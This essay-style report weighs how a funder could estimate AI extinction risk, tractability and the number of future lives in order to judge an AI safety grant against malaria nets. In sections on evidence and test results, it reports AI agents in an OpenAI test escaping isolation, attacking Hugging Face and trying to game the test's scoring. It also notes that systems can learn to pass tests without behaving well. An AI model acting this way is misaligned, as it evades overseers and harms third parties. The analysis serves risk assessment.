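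This list is a poor sample of informed opinion. People who think the risk is negligible rarely resign over it, and journalists have little reason to ask them for an estimate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving and Nanda gave their estimates in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which concedes that its interviewees aren't representative. The list does show that some people who know the technology well think the probability is very high.

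A chatbot's estimate doesn't count as another expert's. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers vary much less than the researchers' do, but that is probably because the models were trained on the same published estimates. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

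### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform public policy. Extinction by AI, unlike a car crash, has no reference class, or set of similar past events that a forecaster could count. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither provides any evidence about whether someone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

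A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Humanity has never experienced a catastrophic asteroid impact, but scientists can estimate how often one should occur by using physics and observations of thousands of small impacts. No tested theory of this kind exists for AI, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

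Forecasters who have been right about other things, such as elections, may not be good at predicting extinction, and normal scoring can hardly detect errors about rare events. To show this, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

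These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, the first number falls to roughly 100,000. If all the questions are about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough, because the two forecasters differ only on such events. So testing people on rare events in general isn't hopeless. The lack of a reference class is a more serious problem, because even someone with a perfect score on a thousand unlikely events might not forecast well about AI.

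Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some scoring rules give an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think that governments must justify restricting people's freedom. This makes sense for a ban on AI models but is less convincing for a research grant, which restricts nobody. They also acknowledge that such forecasts may help private decision-makers.

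Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. In a comment on their essay in AI Snake Oil (since renamed AI as Normal Technology), Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can rule out that it is high, and asked whether the policies should also be good ones in that case.

Another reply is that a funder who won't state a number still acts as if *p* were above or below the threshold. This doesn't reveal what the funder believes, because they might have doubts about *e* or use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. But it does follow that "we can't know *p*" is not in itself a reason to prefer the nets.

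*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that probabilities make people accountable, since we can see who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI progress but doubt that skill at making them carries over to predicting extinction, and so far nobody has shown that it does. A number is still easier to criticise than a phrase. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her view techno-optimistic because she put the risk at only 15%, which is thirty times the grant's threshold.

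One reader of the essay objected that *p* has no clear baseline. With climate change, we can imagine a world in which nobody tries to reduce emissions. A world with AI and no safety work makes little sense, because companies make their AI systems controllable partly because customers want that. This is a problem for estimating the risk "without mitigation". But a funder only needs to imagine the world without one particular grant, which is much easier.

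In October 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in AI as Normal Technology. They consider the recent warnings of extinction sincere but wrong, and bad for AI safety. Still, they think governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes such as pandemics and large cyberattacks, and that AI makes these risks worse. So they might well support a grant to protect computer networks without accepting any estimate of *p*. Someone who shares their view would choose different projects and justify them by the risk of more ordinary disasters.

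### What evidence can change

Two people who start from different estimates can respond correctly to the same evidence and end up further apart. Suppose we learn something that is three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, we should multiply the odds of catastrophe by three. Someone who began at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, now has odds of 3 to 99, which is about 3%. Someone who began at 20%, or 1 to 4, now has odds of 3 to 4, which is about 43%. The gap between them has grown from 19 to 40 percentage points. After three independent pieces of evidence this strong, the first person would be at 21%, roughly where the second began, but the second would be at 87%.

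In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to game it.

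The attack was probably more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. It showed that large numbers of agents can work together on something nobody authorised, and that a leading company can fail to contain them. But it could easily have happened in a safe world. The agents were taking a hacking test and seem to have been after a better score, and AI as Normal Technology points out that the attack did no known harm to ordinary people. A likelihood ratio of two or three is therefore easier to defend than one of twenty.

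The ratio also depends on what someone expected beforehand. A sceptic might have arrived at 1% by multiplying a 50% chance that advanced agents would act outside their authority by a 2% chance that this would end in catastrophe. The attack shows that they do act this way, so the sceptic should now say 2%. Someone whose estimate was 20%, and who was already 95% sure that agents would do such things, should move only to about 21%. Further reports of the same attack shouldn't change either estimate.

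An attack like this could be evidence that AI is dangerous and still lower *p* if people respond to it. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists had expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

AI Impacts and FRI both asked their questions before the attack, so their results don't show how experts reacted to it. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which could mean 2% or 30%. A small October poll, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, asked 103 researchers whether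 self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible and another 33% somewhat plausible, but these answers can't be converted into a value of *p*.

A small update can change the grant decision for a funder near the 0.5% threshold. A funder who agreed with the median superforecaster, at 0.38%, would cross it after seeing evidence only 1.3 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one. A funder at 0.1% would need evidence about five times as likely. A funder already at 1% or 20% would make the grant with or without the attack.

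### Choosing the ends of the range

The funder should first write down the question. In the running example, it could be "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe by 2100, if everyone else's safety work goes ahead but this grant doesn't?"

The next step is to convert or remove estimates of other quantities. The MIT study is removed because it covers much smaller disasters. FRI's 2026 numbers are for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, most of which would leave many survivors, so they can serve only as a rough ceiling for sudden extinction. Williams's 70% needs to be adjusted for the chance of regulation or a slowdown. The AI Impacts question has no deadline, so using its answers for the period to 2100 assumes that most of the risk comes before then.

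Both ends of the range should follow the same rule, or the funder can get any answer by being strict with one side. One reasonable rule is to leave out the lowest quarter of the superforecasters and the highest quarter of the AI researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor put the superforecasters' lower quartile at least 100 times lower than 12%, so it is at most 0.12%. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 26% of the researchers gave a probability of 25% or more. Rounding 0.12% down to 0.1% gives a range of 0.1% to 25%. This range excludes Soares and Krueger, as well as the forecasters who think the risk is practically zero. A funder who wants to include one group should have a reason for still excluding the other.

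Most of the remaining effort should go into the end of the range closer to the threshold. For this grant, it makes no difference whether the top of the range is 25% or 70%, but a good argument for raising the bottom from 0.1% to 0.6% would settle the funding decision.

Without such an argument, the decision isn't robust. The grant saves 400 expected lives at the bottom of the range and 100,000 at the top, compared with 2,000 for nets. To match nets at every point in the range, the grant would have to be at least five times as effective.

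A funder willing to average over the range has an easier decision. A 5% chance that the researchers' median answer of 10% is right brings *p* to 0.5%, even if it is otherwise zero. Such a funder should decline the grant because of *p* only if they are more than 95% sure that the researchers' number is far too high. The same reasoning would apply to any alarming published number, so the funder needs a reason to think AI researchers know more about this risk than other people do. Narayanan and Kapoor may well think the researchers don't, but being 95% sure of that takes a lot of confidence about a risk that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can estimate.

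## Setting a range for how much of the risk money can remove

A funder who settles on a 10% probability of catastrophe still has to decide whether $10 million would change it. People usually call this question "tractability", which can mean the share of the risk that any amount of work could remove (*f*), the rate at which returns fall as spending grows, or what one more grant removes (*e*). One of these can be high while another is low. For example, safe AI might be entirely achievable, while another $10 million achieves nothing because the field already has more money than good researchers.

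### Reading all three from one curve

Suppose that extra spending on AI safety, beyond what the baseline already includes, removes this share of the tractable risk:

share removed = *M* / (*M* + *K*)

Here *M* is the extra spending and *K* is the amount that would remove half of the tractable risk. If *K* is $100 billion, the first $10 million removes one ten-thousandth of that risk, as in the running example.

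| Extra spending so far | Tractable risk removed | Removed by the next $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| $100 billion | 50% | 1 in 40,000 |
| $300 billion | 75% | 1 in 160,000 |
| $900 billion | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The middle column approaches 100% but never reaches it. At 100%, the fraction *f* of the whole risk would be removed. The right-hand column shows how fast returns fall, and *e* is the entry in that column that applies when the funder gives.

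The grant has to remove 1 in 20,000 to match malaria nets, so on this curve it stops being the better choice once others have added about $41 billion. Others might add that much. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns of a possible "funding shock" and cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in potential philanthropic spending, though only part of it would go to AI safety. A funder who expects a large inflow should start from a lower row of the table, unless early work is worth much more than late work.

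Nobody has measured the real curve. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefit should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The reasoning is that if a solution is as likely to cost between $1 billion and $2 billion as between $10 billion and $20 billion, both doublings have the same chance of reaching it. On such a curve, another $10 million adds about ten times as much expected benefit in a field that has spent $1 billion as in one that has spent $10 billion.

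The Global Priorities Project explains that this can only hold over a limited range, because the probabilities would otherwise not add up to one. It also fails if part of the work has a large, predictable cost. If making AI safe requires $50 billion of routine engineering, the first few billion may achieve nothing unless the rest follows.

### How much any effort could remove

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came fairly close to asking about *f* in a survey of people working on long-term AI risk. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger 2021) reports answers from 44 of the roughly 117 people he contacted. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because humanity did too little technical safety research, compared with a huge effort such as ten thousand top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before advanced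 AI arrives. He also asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%.

Dividing one by the other suggests that technical research could remove about two thirds of the risk from AI that doesn't do what people want. The ratio is only a rough guide and varies a lot between respondents. One answered 20% and 90%, reasoning that technical research is necessary but far from sufficient. Another answered 10% and 5%, because an effort on that scale might also prevent disasters caused by failures to cooperate. Others thought that developers might ignore a solution, or that no solution exists. Since *f* covers every kind of work, including regulation, it should be somewhat higher than an estimate for technical research alone.

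Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort and at 7% under his most ambitious plan, a reduction of about nine tenths. But *p* already includes the work that others will do, which his 75% mostly leaves out, and much of the reduction depends on governments and company leaders rather than on donations.

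A range of 0.2 to 0.9 for *f* covers most of these views. This range is narrow for this subject, since the top is less than five times the bottom, and *f* cannot exceed 1. The uncertainty about *e* is far larger.

### Estimates per researcher

The simplest way to estimate *e* is to guess what the whole field achieves and divide by its size. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, does this for a middle case and a low case. The middle case assumes a 50% chance that the field cuts the risk by five percentage points, with 2,500 researchers working for five years. Each researcher then removes 10 microdooms, or 2 a year. The low case assumes a 1% chance of a one-point cut, with 10,000 researchers working for 20 years, which comes to 0.0005 microdooms per researcher per year.

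At these rates, the 40 researcher-years that the $10 million grant pays for remove 80 microdooms in the middle case and 0.02 in the low case. The grant would have to remove 0.25 microdooms to match bed nets.

Dividing the total effect by the number of researchers gives the average effect of a researcher, which is probably larger than the effect of adding one more. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, which uses the same method, points out that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have. On the curve above, once the field has spent an extra $100 billion, each $10 million has removed an average of 1/20,000 of the tractable risk, but the next $10 million removes only half as much.

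Another approach is to assume a fixed cut in risk for each doubling of the field's total effort. A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania used this approach in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) to decide on a career. He assumed that each doubling removes 5% of the risk, that the field's total effort is about 15,000 researcher-years, and that 30% of a new researcher's work wouldn't have happened otherwise. He concluded that a new researcher does as much good as someone who donates $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities.

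The student later corrected the post. He had attributed a probability of 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose actual estimate was 25%, and he no longer knew where the smaller number came from. He now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. But the weakest input is the 5%, which he says nobody has measured. He took it from the bottom of a 5–10% range that a forum commenter had suggested.

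On his assumptions, 40 researcher-years are about 0.4% of a doubling and remove 1/17,000 of the risk. In the running example, the grant removes 1/10,000 of half the risk, or 1/20,000 of all of it. The match is a coincidence and shouldn't reassure anyone, because the example's numbers are invented too. But his method gives a threshold that is easier to discuss. If *p* is 1%, the grant beats nets if doubling the field's effort removes more than about 2.2% of the risk.

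His 5% is a share of all the risk, so it already includes *f*. A funder who also multiplies the result by *f* counts the same pessimism twice.

| Method | Counted | Guessed | Microdooms removed by 40 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a total, low case | Roughly how many people work in the field now | The field's effect and its future size | 0.02 |
| Dividing a total, middle case | The same | The same | 80 |
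| Cut per doubling, *p* = 0.75% | The same | The 5%, the 30%, *p* and future growth | 0.4 |
| Cut per doubling, *p* = 25% | The same | The same | 14 |

The highest estimate is 4,000 times the lowest, and people are the only thing anyone has counted. Even an accurate average would be a poor guide to a particular team, because research output is very uneven. The student cites a study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output.

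Experts could estimate *e* directly, but few people have useful intuitions about one ten-thousandth of a risk. Asking them what doubling the field would do is probably better, since they can at least imagine that change.

### A model of computing power

Economists can also model how safety research lowers risk, although they still have to choose the inputs. Charles Jones does this for society as a whole, in a model discussed later in this report. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single AI company that divides its computing power among developing more capable systems, making them safer and serving customers.

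Gan's model covers an 18-month "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The company initially gives 5% of its computing power to safety, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is 75%. Gan then moves computing power from customers to safety, while limiting the loss of service to customers during the takeoff to 11.5%. The best schedule he found starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety and returns to 5% halfway through the gain in capability. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial probability is 25%, it falls to 14%.

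The size of the effect depends on how Gan connects research to danger:

risk per month = danger × exp(−*S*)

Danger rises with the capability of the systems and with how fast that capability grows. Adding 0.69 to *S*, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the risk in every later month. When 5% of computing power goes to safety, *S* grows by 0.086 a month, so one year of research cuts the risk in every later month by 64%. Gan assumes that half of this learning would happen without dedicated computing power, for example from studying systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power given to safety, so quadrupling that power doubles this half and makes learning one and a half times as fast overall.

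The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the monthly risks, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). The fall from 75% to 51% and the fall from 25% to 14% are the same result, because the policy removes just under half of *H* in both cases. The starting probability is an input, so neither result is evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

The 0.086 figure doesn't come from observing safety research either. Gan took a judgement from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, that a system of independent safety assessments would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. He treated this system as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start and calculated how productive safety research must be for such a pause to have that effect. The schedule ends at 51% under this judgement, but at 58% if the assessments would lower the risk only to 50%, and at 43% if they would lower it to 30%.

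Gan has data showing that Anthropic's spending on computing power doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and that safety took about 6% of the company's research computing in one week of 2026. These figures describe how much computing power goes into safety, but they don't measure how much it improves safety.

Gan also tests what happens if safety research is only a quarter as productive and the danger stays the same. A constant safety share of 14.5% then removes 11% of the cumulative hazard, compared with 37% in his main scenario. If safety research yields no knowledge, moving computing power to it from capability research makes a catastrophe more likely, because dangerous systems spend longer in use at each level of capability.

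We can use the model to estimate roughly how much of the risk $10 million would remove. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If a takeoff began at that rate and spending kept doubling every six months, 18 months of computing would cost about $112 billion. Raising safety's constant share from 5% to 14.8% would take about $11 billion of that and remove 38% of the cumulative hazard. On average, each $10 million would remove about 1/2,900 of the risk, seven times as much as the grant in the running example. But this estimate is for a company that already has the chips, systems and staff, which a charity with $10 million does not have.

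In this kind of model, *f* also depends on what counts as "work". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies. Requiring all three to use 25% of their computing power for safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while a common limit on how fast they develop AI lowers it to 4%. Someone who believes this model should therefore set *f* at about 0.3 if the computing requirement is the only possible remedy, and above 0.9 if an enforced agreement to limit speed is possible.

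### Why better test results don't give a value for *e*

Suppose the grant pays for a training method that halves the rate at which an AI system fails a set of alignment tests, from 4% to 2%. The tests check, for example, whether the system deceives its users. This result is real evidence that the researchers achieved something, but it doesn't show that they halved the risk.

That conclusion requires an assumption about how much of the risk of catastrophe comes from failures like the ones in the tests. If all of it does, and the method works equally well outside the tests, the risk halves, but if only 1% of it does, the risk falls by 0.5%. In Gan's model, halving the risk adds 0.69 to safety knowledge, about eight months of normal progress, but we can't tell from the test results whether the method added 0.69 or zero. Gan measures knowledge by the reduction in hazard, "not in publications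 or evaluation tasks", which avoids the problem in theory but leaves funders with nothing they can observe.

The share of the risk that money can remove could well be small. Companies tend to fix the failures they can see, so a catastrophe is more likely to come from one that the tests missed. Training can also teach a system to pass tests rather than behave well. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were mainly trying to work out how a test was scored.

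A funder might reply that the share doesn't have to be large. If *p* is 1% and the grant alone halves these failures, it matches nets as long as the failures account for at least 1 in 20,000 of the risk. This is fair, but it assumes that the failures wouldn't have been halved without the grant. Companies want their products to pass such tests anyway, so they might have found a similar method a few months later.

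Researchers can check part of the premise by training a system on some tests and seeing whether it also fails less often on others that they kept back. Even if it does, they would still be assuming that the improvement carries over to a system capable of escaping human control, because nobody can safely test that.

### When a grant might do harm

So far the grant has either helped or done nothing. Suppose instead that it has a probability *h* of adding as much risk as it would otherwise remove. The expected effect is then:

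(1 − *h*) × *e* − *h* × *e* = *e* × (1 − 2*h*)

At *h* = 0.3 only 40% of *e* is left, and at *h* = 0.5 none is. The grant in the running example would save 4,000 expected lives if it couldn't do harm, so it matches the bar of 2,000 at *h* = 0.25 and falls behind nets at any higher *h*.

With a higher *p*, the funder can accept a higher *h*, but never more than 0.5. At *p* = 10%, the limit is 0.475. If *h* is 0.6, the expected loss from the grant is 800 lives at *p* = 1% and 8,000 at *p* = 10%. Counting future generations in *V* makes the loss larger. If the possible harm is three times as large as the possible benefit, the expected effect falls to zero at *h* = 0.25.

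People who worry about this mostly worry about three harms. One is that safety research speeds up AI development. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialise. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method safety researchers helped to develop, which made chatbots far more useful. Gan's results suggest that a modest side effect of this kind needn't cancel the benefit. When he assumes that safety computing advances capability a fifth as much as capability research does, the risk under a constant safety share ends at 58.7% instead of 58.1%. But his model has only one company, so it leaves out rivals who copy the improvement.

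Safety work can also give false reassurance. Another commenter argues that it is very hard for such work to be neutral, since even worthless research takes up attention, and exaggerated claims of progress make people complacent. But safety work often gives people more reason to worry, as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack did. The danger is probably greatest when a certificate or an audit takes the place of a stricter rule. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects that the audits won't slow the race, although they could still lower the risk by improving safety work. If the accord makes governments less willing to limit speed, it could do more harm than good.

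The remaining worry is that a grant displaces better work, since research on today's systems might draw people away from the problems of much more capable ones. This matters less if the grant brings in people who would otherwise have worked on neither. The student cites figures from MATS, the training programme, that put growth in applications at 1.8-fold a year and growth in the number of working researchers at only 1.25-fold, so willing newcomers seem plentiful. Experienced supervisors are harder to replace, and a project that hires one may well leave another project without a leader.

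None of this gives a value for *h*. The student suggested a 90% chance that safety work helps and a 10% chance that it does equal harm, which would leave 80% of *e*. The commenter who worried about commercialisation replied that adjusting the model matters less than having a theory of why past work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. This is also good advice for funders, who can ask applicants what a company could build sooner because of the research and who might relax a precaution because of it. They could then, for instance, fund the project on the condition that its most commercially useful results stay private.

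### A range for the running example

The funder could let the size of *e* range from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 1,500. The low end is the low case from LessWrong, converted with *p* at 1% and *f* at 0.5, and the high end is the rough value from Gan's model with the same *f*. The student's assumptions give about 1 in 9,000. With the example's other inputs, the grant saves between 160 and 27,000 expected lives if it does no harm, and the bar of 2,000 is well inside that range.

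The top of the range strongly affects the average. If the funder gives it a 7.5% chance of being right and otherwise expects no effect, the average is 1 in 20,000, which is just enough to match nets. But adding a 7.5% chance of equally large harm brings the average back to zero, so a funder who relies on a small chance of a large benefit has to look just as hard for a small chance of a large harm.

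## Deciding how much of the future to count

The running example sets *V*, the value at stake, at 8 billion lives because it counts only people now alive. A funder could also count the next few generations, or everyone who would ever live if humanity survived. *V* leaves more room for disagreement than any other input. Its published values differ by a factor of about 10²⁶, while the ranges for *p* and *e* in the last two sections each span a factor of 250 or less.

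### Counting only people alive now

A case that counts only living people is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on the moral importance of people who don't exist yet. Shulman and Thornley make such a case to the US government in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, and propose a ten-year programme against all three. It includes prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion, including up to $10 billion for AI.

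They also expect the programme to lower the risk of such a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. This number is a judgement, based on imagining a huge set of worlds like ours and finding it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the total risk at about 1.85% per decade, so the programme would have to remove roughly a twentieth of it.

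The rest is standard cost-benefit analysis. Fewer than 9 billion people will be alive during the decade, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per statistical life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, or $517 billion if only Americans who are already alive are counted. Both figures exceed the cost. With the assumptions they consider more reasonable (0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost.

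Even in the conservative version, the risk reduction could fall from 0.1 to about 0.06 percentage points before the programme failed the government's test, but that test is weak. Cutting the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 points saves 5 million people worldwide, at $80,000 each. With a cut of 0.5 points, the cost per life falls to $16,000, still three times that of malaria nets.

The result also doesn't establish that the AI part is worth its cost. By the same conservative method, $10 billion of AI spending would have to lower the risk by about 15 in a million, and Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the 0.1-point reduction they expect from it. The pandemic part has much better support because pandemics about as damaging as COVID-19 have happened roughly once a century, while AI disasters have no such record. Shulman and Thornley calculate that making those pandemics less frequent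 would be enough to justify the pandemic part.

Shulman and Thornley leave out the distant future partly because they think counting it would justify too much. If losing future generations is overwhelmingly bad, the government should also pay scientists in risky fields to do something else, build permanently isolated underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for it. Voters would never accept this. A private donor doesn't need voters' approval, but should still be suspicious of a premise that supports a favourite grant along with many things the donor would refuse to fund.

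### How many people the future might hold

Most estimates of the future population multiply the number of people that a place could support by the time humanity might live there. The philosopher David Thorstad collects several in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Nick Bostrom imagines a billion people on Earth for a billion years, living a hundred years each, which makes 10¹⁶ lives. He calls this conservative. William MacAskill assumes ten billion people for 500 million years and gets five times as many.

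Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, drawing on work by Toby Newberry, consider three cases: ten billion lives a century for a million years on Earth, 10¹⁹ lives a century for ten billion years in the solar system, and 10²⁵ lives a century for ten trillion years in the Milky Way. Their main estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴, according to *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus 2025), a preprint discussed below.

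These are estimates of how many people could live, and demographers' projections of how many will are far lower. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whom Thorstad cites, project that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. In that case, it makes little difference whether a funder counts a few generations or the whole future.

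Fertility could recover if groups that have many children become a growing share of the population, or if technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly in the high-fertility groups too, and that washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline. But I doubt anyone can confidently forecast births in the year 5000, and a funder who averages over the possibilities would need a lot of confidence to discount a very large future population. Even a 1% chance that Bostrom's figure is right brings the expected number of lives to 10¹⁴.

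The $10 million grant has to save 2,000 expected lives to match nets, so the reduction in risk that it needs is 2,000 divided by *V*:

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 2.5 in 10⁷ |
| Future births if fertility stays low | 30 billion | 7 in 10⁸ |
| Earth for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 2 in 10¹¹ |
| Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 2 in 10¹³ |
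| The solar system | 10²⁷ | 2 in 10²⁴ |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 2 in 10³³ |

At 10¹⁶ lives, almost any positive effect is large enough for the grant to pass. The grant lowers the risk by 5 in 10⁷, which is 2.5 million times the required reduction. If *f* stays at 0.5 but *p* and *e* fall to the low ends of their earlier ranges, 0.1% and 1 in 250,000, the reduction is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.000004, or 2 in a billion. That is still 10,000 times the required reduction.

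The bar should rise as well, because the children the nets save may have descendants, and a funder who counts future people on one side of the comparison has to count them on the other. But the bar would have to rise by a factor of 2.5 million to reverse the result.

### Tiny chances of vast gains

Suppose a stranger asks for $10 million to build a perpetual motion machine and says it has a one in a trillion chance of preventing human extinction. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, funding the machine would save 10,000 lives in expectation, five times as many as spending the same money on bed nets. Nobody can show that the chance isn't one in a trillion. If *V* is large enough, the money goes to whoever makes the most extravagant claim that can't be disproved.

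Philosophers call the willingness to follow expected value this far "fanaticism". An obvious remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, but a sensible cut-off is hard to find. A funder who ignores anything below one in a million would ignore the grant in the running example, although it beats nets without counting any future people. The same funder would consider a hundred such grants presented as one programme, because together they lower the risk by 5 in 100,000.

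Another reply is that the probabilities that matter aren't tiny. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to put the chance of humanity surviving for a billion years either very high or very low. This supports the claim that the future might be enormous, but even if it is, one particular grant is still very unlikely to make the difference.

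The stranger's machine has a simpler weakness, which is that we have no more reason to think it would prevent extinction than cause it. Its expected effect is therefore zero, and remains zero when multiplied by 10¹⁶. A real AI safety project should have better evidence behind it, but a huge *V* also makes the decision extremely sensitive to the probability of harm, *h*. Suppose the grant in the example would add as much risk if it did harm as it would remove if it didn't. The funder should then make the grant at *h* = 49.9999% and refuse it at 50.0001%, because the expected result changes from 10,000 lives saved to 10,000 lost. Nobody can estimate *h* nearly that precisely.

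### How a high risk shrinks the future

Many people who worry about extinction believe both that the risk is high and that the future is enormous. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) points out that these beliefs conflict, because a species that faces a high risk every century probably won't last long.

Suppose that each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and that humanity has the same probability *r* of going extinct in every century. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is:

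*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth four centuries, and if *r* is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *k* and leaves later risk unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *k* × *r*. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth *v*, and everything afterwards, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*, so the gain is:

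*k* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *k* × *v*

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but less future to save. Even eliminating the risk entirely would gain only one century. If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high. Going from 2% to 1% is worth half a century, but going from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of one.

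In the running example, suppose *v* is ten billion lives and the total risk from all causes is 20% a century. The value at stake, *v*/*r*, is then 50 billion lives instead of 10¹⁶. The grant would still save 25,000 expected lives, more than twelve times the bar, so Thorstad's result is no reason to refuse it. But to meet the bar, the grant now has to lower the risk by at least 4 in 100 million, 200,000 times as much as before, and the weak version, with *p* and *e* at their low ends, saves only 100 expected lives.

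This calculation uses the risk from all causes because the grant removes only some of the AI risk, and people it saves from AI can still die in a nuclear war. Thorstad thinks earlier estimates ignored this background risk. In one of them, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie consider a $250 billion biosecurity programme that removes 1% of the risk of extinction from engineered or natural diseases. They assume that, without extinction, Earth's population would be ten billion for a million years. In their most favourable model, the programme costs between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. If humanity faces a total risk of 20% a century and the programme helps only in this one, Thorstad gets $250 to $1,000 per year of life, compared with about $100 for GiveWell's best charities. With a total risk of 1% a century, the cost falls to between $13 and $50.

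He objects similarly to Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives, which requires humanity to survive for a billion years. If the risk were constant, it would have to be below about 2 in a million per century to give even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long. Someone who uses Bostrom's figure but thinks the risk this century is 20% is assuming that the risk will fall by an extraordinary amount.

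The usual reply is that the risk may well be that low later on, or may already be lower than pessimists think. *Extinction risk and longtermism* mentions that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks a fellow economist, Nicholas Stern, overestimated the risk at least tenfold when he put it at 0.1% a year. At 0.1% a year humanity survives for about 1,000 years on average, and at 0.01% for about 10,000. Someone who finds both equally plausible should expect about 5,500 years, which is what a constant risk of 0.018% a year would give, and that is much closer to Ng's low risk than to Stern's high one.

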